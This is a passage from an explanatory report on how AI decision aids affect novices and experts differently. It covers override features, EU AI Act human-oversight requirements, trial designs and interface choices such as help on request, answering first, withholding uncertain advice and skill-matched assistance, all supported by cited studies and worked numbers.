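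Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A test in which nobody risks blame could therefore overstate how often experts will use an override at work.

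Finally, AI output can still influence experts after they override it, because they have already seen it. A writer can delete an AI's draft but stay close to its ideas, and a radiologist can reject a prediction but be less sure of their own reading. If this happens, experts will do worse than they would have alone, even in some cases where they rejected the advice.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

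The EU's AI Act will require an override for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much.

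These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

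The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new clause that allows limits on several requirements, including Article 14, where other EU product law gives at least as much protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements the clause covers.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't set a standard for how well they must do it or mention differences in skill between users. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A provider could supply a working override and a warning about over-reliance without knowing whether experts reject the right outputs, which a trial could test.

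### A test with three arms

The evaluator should randomly assign people, or cases, to one of three arms:

1. no assistance
2. assistance that the user cannot override
3. the same assistance with the override

Comparing the third arm with the first shows whether experts are worse off with the assistant as they would use it in practice. Comparing the third with the second shows what the override adds. Only the comparison with the first arm shows whether the override protects experts, because an override can greatly improve on forced assistance and still leave them worse off than working alone.

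If the assistant gives advice, forced assistance means that the AI's answer is final. The evaluator can then get the second arm's results by scoring the AI alone on the same cases, without recruiting anyone. A writing trial needs people in this arm, who must edit the AI's draft rather than start again. A driving trial also needs people, and could use a simulator.

Where forced use would be unsafe, as with real patients, two arms are enough, one with no assistance and one with assistance and the override. If the right answers become known later, the evaluator can still score the AI's recorded answers.

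The table uses the earlier example, in which the AI is right 80% of the time and users accept half of the advice they disagree with. Each group judges 1,000 cases in each arm. A *correct override* replaces a wrong AI answer with a right one, and a *mistaken override* replaces a right AI answer with a wrong one.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no assistance | 600 | 900 |
| Right with forced assistance | 800 | 800 |
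| Correct overrides | 60 | 90 |
| Mistaken overrides | 160 | 40 |
| Right with the override | 700 | 850 |
| Effect of assistance with the override, in points | +10 | −5 |

The rows are connected by a simple rule:

right with the override = right with forced assistance + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

With the override, the experts get 800 + 90 − 40 = 850 answers right. This recovers half of the 100 right answers they would lose under forced assistance, but it doesn't protect them. The novices also lose half of their gain.

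The experts accepted the AI's wrong answer on 90 cases that they would have got right alone, even though more than two-thirds of their overrides that changed the result were correct. To avoid a loss while still accepting half of the right advice, they would need 140 correct overrides instead of 90. This requirement is equivalent to the break-even ratio of 0.44.

An organisation that later learns the right answers can count correct and mistaken overrides from its ordinary records and use them to compare its assisted staff with the AI alone. It can't tell from those records whether the assistant harms experts, because they don't contain the decisions experts would have made without it, which only the first arm can supply.

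Suppose the trial's plan counts a loss of more than 3 points as harm. If the experts' effect is −1, with an interval from −2.5 to +0.5, the override passes. If the interval runs from −6 to +4, the trial has not shown that the override protects them, even though it found no significant loss. With the standard deviation of 15 points used earlier, and each expert working in one arm, ruling out a 3-point loss takes about 785 experts across the first and third arms, and ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 280. Both figures assume that the true effect is zero and give the trial an 80% chance of ruling out the loss. The trial would usually need fewer experts if each worked in both arms.

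If the override fails, a few extra measurements can help to explain why:

- **Noticing errors.** Ask users to mark anything they think is wrong, and check whether they mark the AI's actual errors.
- **Telling wrong from right.** Compare how often they reject wrong advice with how often they reject right advice.
- **Cost.** Record the time from the appearance of the advice to the finished task, separately for accepted and rejected advice.
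- **Penalties.** Randomly require some users to justify each override or get approval for it, as they would at work.
- **Prior influence.** Have some users record an answer before they see the advice, and check whether this reduces the loss.

The override in the trial should work exactly as it will in the product. For example, if using it at work will require a supervisor's signature, the trial should require one too, instead of a single click.

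### When an override lowers performance

When the AI is more accurate than the expert, an override can lower performance compared with forced assistance. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 97% of the time, an expert who accepts half of its advice would score 90% with no assistance, 97% with forced assistance and 93.5% with the override. The override therefore gives up half of the possible gain. Most of the bail judges were in this position, since they would have made better decisions by following the algorithm.

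That doesn't settle whether to remove the override. The algorithm may leave out something that matters. In Allegheny County, the score measured only one of the things workers had to consider, whereas the bail judges had a single legal aim that the researchers could measure. The successful judges also show that some people add useful information, although the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

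An accurate system can also break after it has passed its tests, as the child-welfare tool did. Suppose a fault cuts the AI's accuracy from 97% to 50% on some cases, and the expert still accepts half of its advice. The expert with the override is then right on 70% of those cases, 20 points better than the AI alone. On the other cases, the override lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the fault affects more than about 15% of cases.

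That threshold falls if experts can recognise a fault. If they accept only a tenth of the wrong advice on the faulty cases but still accept half of the right advice, the override does more good than harm once the fault affects about 8% of cases. The threshold would fall further if the faulty cases led to more serious errors. An evaluator can estimate how often novices and experts catch faults by adding realistic ones to some of the test cases.

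## Changing when and to whom help is shown

An override works only after the user has seen the AI's output. Designers can act earlier by showing help only on request, showing it after the user has answered, withholding it when the AI is unsure, or matching it to the user's skill. In one small mammography study, eight of nine readers, including the two strongest, did better when marks were shown on request. There is less evidence that the other three designs protect skilled users.

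An evaluator can test any of these designs by comparing three conditions within each skill group: no assistance, assistance that always appears immediately, and the new design.

### Help on request

Help that stays hidden until the user asks for it can't distract experts or force them to read explanations they don't need. It should also reduce the harm when the AI fails to mark something, because a reader who hasn't asked for marks has no reason to treat an unmarked area as normal.

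*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* tested this with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms. Clicking on a suspicious spot revealed the software's rating of it, if there was one. The 120 cases included 40 cancers that screening had missed. The scores below are the average share of cancers a reader located at false-alarm rates of up to 10%.

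| Reader, ranked by unaided score | Alone | With marks on request | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologist | 41.1% | 51.3% | +10.2 |
| Non-radiologist | 35.3% | 51.5% | +16.2 |
| Radiologist | 30.2% | 25.7% | −4.5 |
| Radiologist | 24.8% | 28.8% | +4.0 |
| Radiologist | 24.3% | 32.3% | +8.0 |
| Radiologist | 20.2% | 30.4% | +10.2 |
| Non-radiologist | 18.3% | 41.9% | +23.6 |
| Non-radiologist | 16.0% | 25.9% | +9.9 |
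| Non-radiologist | 15.4% | 25.2% | +9.8 |

Regression to the mean would lower the strongest readers' scores, so it can't explain why the top two gained. The one loss amounted to about two cancers and could be due to chance. Average reading time hardly changed.

Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, compared computer marks shown on request with automatic prompts. Nine radiologists and three residents read 200 cases both ways. On a scale that rewards locating cancers with few false alarms, they averaged 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with marks on request, while automatic prompts made no difference. The abstract reports no results by skill, and three residents would be too few to settle whether the effect depends on it.

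AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* gives more striking figures for readers' sensitivity, 91% (73 of 80 cancers) with marks on request and 84% (67 of 80) with prompts. But these may be the share of cancers the software could mark in each mode, not the readers' results, because the software showed prompts only above a certain level of suspicion. Twelve readers would also have made 960 decisions about the 80 cancers in each condition, so their average is unlikely to be a whole number of cancers in both. The scores of 0.57 and 0.62 are safer to cite.

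This design works badly for novices who don't know where to look, because the software can't alert them to a cancer they never click on. In the nine-reader study, the average reader neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 spots where the software had correctly marked a cancer. The radiologists missed more of these spots (6.5) than the non-radiologists (3.8), who clicked on more places. But the non-radiologists had practised on 60 cases beforehand, so real beginners might do worse.

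Novices may also ask too often and learn less, as the chess players with a help button did. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked an AI for help with puzzles more often when asking was easy. When they later worked unaided, those who had asked got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more.

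A trial of help on request should therefore log every request and end with a test without help. In imaging, it should also count how often a reader clicks on a real cancer, sees no mark and dismisses it, because the missing mark can falsely reassure the reader.

### Answering before seeing the advice

When users must answer first, experts search the whole scan and form a view before the AI can influence them. A writing assistant that comments on the user's draft instead of writing one works similarly.

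*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of showing AI help in an online study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers pooled the last three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the results don't isolate the effect of answering first.

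They also divided participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Answer first, ask or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Enjoy mental effort more | – | 8% | 29% |
| Enjoy mental effort less | – | 9% | 26% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the three designs prevented much of the harm, but people using them still did far worse than people without AI. Across all questions, people did about equally well with the three designs (57%) and with immediate suggestions (56%), and better than without AI (42%).

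Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs helped people more if they enjoy mental effort. That holds on their stricter measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, success on that measure rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effort more, and from 3% to 6% among the others, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved about equally at picking the right ingredient, and the published comparisons don't directly test whether the benefit differed between them. The study also grouped people by motivation, which is not the same as skill.

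*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers, but they took no longer than those who saw the output at once. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it made their answers less accurate, although seeing its output at once improved their accuracy only marginally.

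If answering first makes people accept less advice, whether good or bad, novices lose some of their gain. In the earlier example, where users accept half of the advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, novices gain 10 points and experts lose 5. If answering first cuts acceptance to a quarter, novices gain 5 points and experts lose 2.5.

Whether the user or the AI answers first may matter less when the AI can discuss the case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen), 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion after theirs, and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not significant. According to *AI as teammate in medical diagnosis* (2025), the clinicians' first diagnoses influenced the AI's second opinions, probably because the AI had received those diagnoses. An AI that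 reads the user's answer first may repeat the user's mistake, so the system should record the AI's opinion before showing it the user's answer.

A trial should measure how often novices and experts accept right and wrong advice with each order. The design protects experts without hurting novices only if people accept wrong advice less often and still accept right advice almost as often.

### Withholding advice when the AI is unsure

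Withholding the AI's advice when it is likely to be wrong gives experts fewer chances to abandon a right answer. How much this harms novices depends on how good the withheld advice would have been. In both rows of the next table, the AI is right 80% of the time overall, novices 60% of the time on every kind of case, and experts 90% of the time. Everyone accepts half of the advice.

| AI's accuracy | Novices, always advised | Novices, advice withheld when unsure | Experts, always advised | Experts, advice withheld when unsure |
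|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on three-quarters of cases, 50% on the rest | +10 | +11.25 | −5 | 0 |
| 90% on half of cases, 70% on the rest | +10 | +7.5 | −5 | 0 |

Withholding the AI's uncertain advice removes the experts' average loss in both rows. It helps novices in the first row, where that advice is worse than their own judgement, but hurts them in the second, where the advice is better. This approach doesn't work if the AI is often wrong when it is confident.

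Uncertain advice can still be useful. The gains reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* came from 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model was right on only 46 of them, yet showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by about 10 points on average. Showing two possible answers may therefore be better than showing none, although people still adopted wrong AI answers more than half the time.

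Withholding some advice can also affect how people treat the rest. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group always received advice from an AI. The AI withheld advice from the other group on two decisions between the third and the sixth. The "experts" were the roughly 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest.

| Advice accepted | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
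|---|---|---|
| Experts whose first answer was wrong, before any withholding | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Experts whose first answer was wrong, afterwards | 41.4% | 67.2% |
| All experts, last two decisions | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else, last two decisions | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Among experts who had started with a wrong answer, acceptance of the AI's advice stayed high when the AI sometimes withheld it and fell when the AI always gave it. The drop among everyone else was not statistically significant, but it suggests possible harm to novices. Having less advice to weigh explained only about 2 percentage points of the experts' higher acceptance.

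All the advice was sound, and the AI withheld it at random rather than when it was unsure, so these results don't show that withholding protects experts from bad advice. In an exploratory analysis, withholding had a more favourable effect on final accuracy for self-rated experts than for other people (p = 0.036), but this doesn't establish that the experts' accuracy rose. The effect of withholding on acceptance also depended on how skilled people thought they were, but the researchers found no such link with the accuracy of people's first answers. The same pattern might therefore not appear among people who are experts by measured skill.

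To test a real rule for withholding advice, an evaluator should record the advice the AI would have given and compare it with novices' and experts' unaided answers to the same cases. This shows which group the withheld advice would have helped. The trial also needs to measure how people respond to the advice they still receive.

### Matching help to skill

Giving detailed help to novices and little or none to experts should prevent both the harm from unneeded explanations and the loss from wrong advice. Withholding an assistant from experts makes sense only if it harms them. If the pattern is levelling, they would lose a benefit. The evaluator should therefore first confirm that there is a crossover, then compare help matched to expertise with giving everyone the same help.

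An assistant that infers skill from what people type can mistake novices for experts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, analysed 1,198 questions to a company's AI assistant and found that experts wrote longer questions with more jargon than intermediate users. But when they tested 13 employees on exam questions about the company's product, the novices' questions were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon. Novices had often copied the wording of the exam. An assistant that relied on length and jargon would have given them the short, technical answers meant for experts.

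The researchers avoided this problem by estimating each person's expertise from their role and experience. On the questions where people used the assistant, tailored answers raised average scores from 49.2% to 56.0% among five novices and from 68.3% to 74.2% among four experts. However, they lowered the average from 56.3% to 51.3% among four intermediate users. The groups are too small to show whether tailoring works. Li and colleagues also warn that people with the same role and experience can differ in what they know.

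Personalizing advice may not help people at one level of expertise more than those at another. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with less investment expertise felt more influenced by an AI's advice, but the study detected no difference by expertise in how much personalization mattered.

Job title is an unreliable guide to who will benefit from help. Two non-radiologists in the nine-reader study outperformed every radiologist when reading alone. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, sensitivity rose by about 3 points with the software among both breast specialists and residents. Years of experience also didn't predict which radiologists benefited in the chest X-ray experiment.

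Suppose a hospital has 60 junior and 40 senior readers. Without the assistant, 40 of the juniors and 15 of the seniors are right 60% of the time, and everyone else is right 90% of the time. The assistant raises the less skilled readers' accuracy by 10 percentage points and lowers the more skilled readers' accuracy by 5.

| Who gets the assistant | Less skilled readers helped | More skilled readers harmed | Average effect across all 100, in points |
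|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55 | 45 | +3.25 |
| Juniors only | 40 | 20 | +3.0 |
| Anyone who gets 7 or fewer right on a 10-case test | about 46 | about 3 | +4.4 |
| All the less skilled readers, and nobody else | 55 | 0 | +5.5 |

Assigning the assistant by job title does slightly worse than giving it to everyone. It denies help to 15 seniors who need it and gives it to 20 juniors whom it harms. Even a ten-case test does better, although about nine of the less skilled readers pass by luck and lose the assistant. A longer test would reduce these mistakes, and the hospital should repeat it as people's skills change.

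### Is it fair to give colleagues different tools?

Giving the assistant to some colleagues and not others can be unfair even if it improves average performance. People who get it may feel publicly labelled as weak, while those who don't may look slow beside assisted colleagues and lose pay or promotion if the employer rewards speed. Novices who always get detailed help may also not learn enough to work without it.

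But giving everyone the same tool also treats people unequally if it improves some people's work and worsens others'. It can also harm people other than staff, such as a patient whose cancer an expert misses because of the assistant. That patient doesn't benefit from every reader having the same software.

A reasonable compromise is to use a skill test to set each person's default and let them change it. Li and colleagues similarly recommend letting users control how the assistant adapts to them. The employer should keep the test scores from managers and set separate speed targets for people working with and without the assistant.

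People may still choose badly, as METR's developers might have done when they believed that AI was saving them time. The employer should therefore tell employees how the assistant affected people with similar test scores. A trial can test whether offering the choice helps by letting a randomly selected group change their default while the others keep theirs.
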